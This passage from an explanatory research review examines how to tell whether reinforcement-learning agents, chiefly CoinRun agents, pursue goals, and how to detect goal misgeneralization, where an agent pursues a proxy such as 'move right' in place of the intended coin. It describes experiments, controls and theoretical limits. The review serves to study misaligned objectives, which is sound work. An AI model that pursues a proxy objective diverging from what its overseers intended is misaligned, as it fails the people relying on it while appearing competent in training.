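A thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it. They clearly count the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as an agent. It can play well without searching ahead, and "win at Go" is a much shorter description than a complete rule for its moves, which would be a huge list of numbers. The lack of memory in the main CoinRun networks therefore doesn't rule out describing them as pursuing goals.

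Orseau's team tested the method in a grid with four colored balloons. Experimenters steered a triangle around the grid, and the team used the method to calculate whether its path looked like the pursuit of a balloon or the result of a rule. The rules could use only the type of square ahead and the last move. Six types of square and four moves give 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. In the goal-directed model, the triangle usually took a best step toward its balloon but sometimes made a mistake.

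When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the goal explanation made the path about 940 times as probable as the rule explanation did. When it ran in circles, the rule explanation fit much better. The rule explanation also fit better when the triangle followed the walls, which needs only the rule "turn right when there is a wall ahead", though it might look like a wish to avoid walls. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The calculation classified it as a device when goals had to stay fixed, and as an agent when the researchers allowed goals to change partway.

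In CoinRun, "run right and jump when something is in the way" could also be either an objective or a rule. The scripted policy that only moves right collected nearly as many moved coins as a trained agent, so a simple rule reproduces part of the trained agent's behavior. Avoiding saws and enemies requires a longer rule, and whether the goal explanation is more probable depends on how heavily the prior penalizes the extra length. The maze agent is a clearer case because one short goal explains the many different routes it takes to the top-right corner.

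Langosco's team checked their definition in a 20 by 20 grid. They wrote scripts to generate four kinds of path and calculated how well each explanation fitted them. In the table, a smaller −log *p* means the path is more probable under that explanation.

| Scripted path | −log *p*, goal | −log *p*, rule | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
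| Goal moved, shortest route to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 6.74% |
| Goal moved, shortest route to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The definition sorted the paths correctly. The path in the second row is goal-directed but earns no reward, so it is an example of goal misgeneralization. The path in the third row is not goal-directed, so it is a capability failure.

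No trained network produced these paths, so the check doesn't show that any network pursues a goal. The conditions were also favorable. The candidate goals included every accessible square, so the correct one was always on the list, and the best route to each square is easy to find in a small grid. For CoinRun, where this calculation is intractable, researchers would need a sensible list of objectives and a good player for each one.

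### Not recognizing a moved coin

An agent that seeks coins but doesn't recognize one in an unfamiliar place will run past it. Langosco and colleagues allow for this in their opening example, saying that the agent "might not recognize the coin" once it has moved. In the 2021 analysis by jbkjr and Langosco, the network's detection of coins seemed to depend on their surroundings, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

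Testing on more levels does not remove the problem. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a coin-seeking agent can't recognize any moved coin, in which case it behaves like one that moves right. With the other numbers from the example, the odds of coin-seeking against either rival after *n* missed coins are

0.8 × (0.05 / 0.60)ⁿ + 0.2.

The first term soon vanishes, but the second never shrinks. Even after thousands of missed coins, coin-seeking keeps a probability of about 9 percent.

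The coin's position on the screen matters too. On ordinary levels, coins never appeared in the left half of the screen, where a coin ends up once the character has passed it. So an agent that ignores a coin ahead of it gives better evidence than one that fails to turn back for one it has passed. This weakens Armstrong's example of an agent jumping against the end wall with the coin visible to its left.

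As a control, researchers could keep the coin in its usual surroundings by copying the end of a level, including the coin and wall, into the middle of a longer level. The route to the real end would branch off just before the copy. If the agent took that route, unfamiliar surroundings would be a poor explanation for its passing up the coin. If it went to the coin, the result would show only that it recognized something there, because an agent that heads for walls might do the same.

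A probe could also show whether the network detects the coin as the agent passes it, though not whether the policy uses the information.

### Episodes that ended at the coin

In training, the coin was next to the end wall, and touching the coin always ended the episode. The agent therefore never had a coin behind it, never reached the wall without finding a coin there, and never had to stop at the wall. Its behavior in these situations could reflect a lack of training as much as an objective.

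This affects the permeable-wall test as well. In the example, a wall-seeking agent had a 10 percent chance of running through. If that is the chance that such an agent never learned to stop, it will run through every time or not at all, and runs after the first add almost no evidence. "Move right" is still the more probable explanation, but by a factor of about ten rather than the enormous factor that 114 independent runs would give.

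Leaving a few steps of open ground between the coin and the wall during training would help, because an agent that jumped over the coin would then see it on the left and have to go back for the reward. The agent would learn to recognize coins on that side and return to them, even though the coin stayed at the right-hand end of the level. The gap would have to be narrow, because an agent that went to the wall and stayed there would miss some rewards, and training could begin to correct that behavior.

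To test whether the agent can go left, researchers could also put it, without retraining, in a level where the route to the end wall leads left for a while. If the agent follows this route but doesn't go left for a coin, a general inability to go left can't explain its failure.

### Harder and longer routes

Moving an object can change how hard it is to reach. Getting to a coin on a high ledge may require a precise jump that getting to the end of the level did not, and the route may be longer or pass more enemies. An agent that seeks coins might then fail because it lacks the skill, or reasonably choose something nearer.

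To control for this, researchers could run an expert, trained with the true reward on moved coins, through every test level and keep only the levels where it reaches the coin about as quickly and reliably as it reaches the end of an ordinary level. A coin that is easy to reach creates the opposite problem, because an agent can hit it by accident. Running Langosco's invisible-coin baseline on the same levels would estimate how often this happens.

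### Making the agent pay for an object

In a detour test, the agent has to give something up to reach an object. In *Team Shard Status Report*, Udell (2022) announced a plan to test whether a CoinRun agent valued only coins, a few of the things that appeared with coins in training, or all of them. In the comments, the team explained that they would offer the agent several such objects at once, so that going to one took it away from another. If the agent changes its choice as one object moves closer, it must value both to some degree. The team was already switching to text adventures by then, and the post reports no results from the CoinRun test.

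An agent's detour to reach the object rules out most accidental hits and shows that the agent responded to the object. If the agent doesn't take the detour, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not value the object, may not recognize it, or may find the detour too long. Researchers should start with a very short detour and lengthen it gradually. They should also offer an unfamiliar object of the same size to check whether the agent approaches anything new.

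In CoinRun, distance is a surprisingly weak cost. Suppose the coin is *a* steps away on one branch of a fork and the wall is *b* steps away on the other, and the agent values them at *c* and *w*. With the training discount, an ideal planner chooses the coin if

*c* × 0.999^*a* > *w* × 0.999^*b*.

An agent that values the coin half as much as the wall will choose the coin only once the wall is about 693 steps farther away, which is several times the length of a typical episode. A 5 percent risk of death lowers the expected reward as much as 51 extra steps do, so a detour past a hazard would be a stronger test than extra distance, as long as the agent has shown that it can handle the hazard.

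Real agents may not weigh detours this way. The maze agent that Mini's team studied took a detour for cheese near the corner but refused a shorter one elsewhere, although a few extra steps reduce the discounted reward by less than 1 percent. Its choices depended on the cheese's location as well as the detour's length, so a detour in one place doesn't measure how much the agent values cheese in general.

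### Changing one cue at a time

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that avoids several of these problems. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand, and has to collect a pill at the left or right end of the crossbar. Agent A trained only on mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

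Both agents went to the pill at least 98.7 percent of the time on mazes like those in A's training. Déletang and colleagues then changed the pill's position and the floor independently, and estimated how often each agent's choice matched each cue.

| Cue the researchers set | Agent A's choice matches it | Agent B's choice matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Pill on the right | 47.3% | 99.6% |
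| One type of floor | 99.6% | 51.5% |
| The other type of floor | 98.7% | 49.7% |

Agent A followed the floor and largely ignored the pill, while B did the opposite. Observation alone could not show this because each floor always came with the same pill position. If *T* is the agent's choice, *R* the pill's position and *F* the floor, the effect of putting the pill on the left is

*P*(*T* = left | do(*R* = left)) = Σ_f *P*(*T* = left | *F* = *f*, *R* = left) × *P*(*F* = *f*).

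The "do" means the researchers set the pill's position themselves. The sum weights each floor by how common it is overall, not by how often it appears with a pill on the left. Agent A almost always goes left on one floor and almost never on the other, so its average is near one half.

Both arms of the maze are the same length, so moving the pill doesn't make the task harder. The agent also has to choose an arm before it touches anything that ends the episode. Agent A still might not have learned to tell where the pill was, although agent B shows that this kind of agent can learn to respond to it.

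Moving the pill alone would have shown that agent A wasn't following it, but not what A was following instead. Déletang and colleagues point out that finding the other cue can be much harder than discovering the problem. Their maze had only one other obvious cue. In CoinRun, the coin appeared together with a wall, the end of the level and a long run to the right, and each needs its own test. A fuller experiment would vary the coin and the wall independently and measure the policy's action probabilities in all four combinations.

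### When chosen environments reveal a reward

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how much such experiments can reveal to an observer who tries to work out an agent's reward from its behavior. It distinguishes two obstacles.

Different reward numbers can describe the same preferences. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead an optimal agent to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant or changing the scale does not affect its choices. An agent that values everything equally might also behave in any way. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it is harmless except in the case of the indifferent agent.

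The other obstacle is that two different sets of preferences can produce the same behavior in the environments observed so far. Langosco and colleagues connect this ambiguity to goal misgeneralization, since an agent may not encounter situations where its objective and the intended one lead to different behavior until after training. Observing the agent in new environments can help resolve the ambiguity.

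Amin and Singh prove that an observer with complete control over how actions lead from one state to another can recover the reward to any desired precision, up to the harmless differences. The method has two stages:

1. The observer offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst.
2. For every other state, the agent can either stay there or take a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer changes the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state lies between the two extremes.

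A single environment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1 percent, it would take about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to find the values in between.

Most experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also considered an observer who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. In one of their examples, which is in effect a detour test, an agent goes to square *y*, at most 4 steps away, instead of square *x*, at least 11 steps away. If the agent stays where it arrives and values nothing else, and the discount is 0.8 per step as in their simulations, the reward at *y* must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of the reward at *x*. The largest reward in the simulations was 10, and even the best single-maze method's estimate of some square's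 reward was off by more than 5 on average.

The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally for the same reward in every environment and that the observer knows how each environment works. CoinRun agents don't meet these conditions. They die on some levels and may lack the skills that unfamiliar levels require. A network trained on ordinary levels also may not have a single reward that explains its behavior everywhere. The proof shows that a lack of suitable environments can be overcome, but it doesn't solve the problems of recognition and skill.

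### An agent's beliefs about reward

Amin and Singh's optimal agents act as if they know where their actions lead. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent whose actions depend on an internal world model the observer can't see. They assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training, and that the agent chooses what is best according to that model. They then ask which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment.

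Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. It has learned how each affects a disease and blood pressure, and doctors now want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. The researchers construct two internal models that agree on everything observed in training but would lead the system to choose different treatments for these patients. The advantage the system expects from the second treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because this range includes zero, an observer can't rule out either treatment as the system's choice.

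The uncertainty increases if the system pursues a proxy. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, the training data place no limits on the advantage. If the proxy is satisfied at least 90 percent of the time when the measured outcome is good, the advantage can range from −0.64 to 0.82. Knowing that something will change, but not how, also leaves every decision possible.

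Moving the coin cannot show whether a CoinRun agent pursues the wall for its own sake or pursues reward and expects to receive it at the wall. Either agent would run past the coin, but the two would probably respond differently to learning that reaching the wall no longer brings reward. The main CoinRun networks have no memory, so they can't learn this during a run, and retraining them would change what the researchers wanted to measure.

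These limits apply to predictions about environments in which nobody has observed the agent. Relocation tests are still useful, and Bellot's team proves that competence in several environments narrows the range of possible behavior. Someone who has watched an agent on moved-coin levels can predict its behavior on more of them fairly well, but predicting what it will do in a level with two coins or no wall requires further assumptions.

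### Whether there is a goal to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system pursues a goal. They say a measurement shows only how well a chosen model of goals and agents fits the system.

One argument is that further tests can always raise finer distinctions between goals. A mouse that runs to cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. In CoinRun, an agent whose goal is "touch a coin that is beside a wall" rather than "touch the coin" would ignore a coin on open ground. We could say that it failed to recognize the coin or that it wanted something else, and which we say is partly a choice of description. Either way, we can predict its behavior by testing it with coins beside walls and coins on open ground.

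Rajcic and Søgaard are equally skeptical of looking for goals inside a network, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the maze experiments, because researchers there changed activations inside one network and observed the effect on its route. Finding a pattern that many separately trained networks share is a different and probably harder problem.

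Rajcic and Søgaard disagree with Orseau's team less than it appears. Orseau and colleagues also call their result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior knowledge, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. Their criticism undermines a claim that "move right" is a CoinRun agent's one true goal, but not the claim that the agent's runs fit "move right" better than "get the coin", because the latter compares how well two descriptions predict behavior.

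More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested behavior and internal representations together in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model navigate grids and used its activations to estimate where it represented itself and the goal. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the estimated one. This suggests that many errors came from the model representing the grid incorrectly, though some of these moves could have matched the estimated grid by chance.
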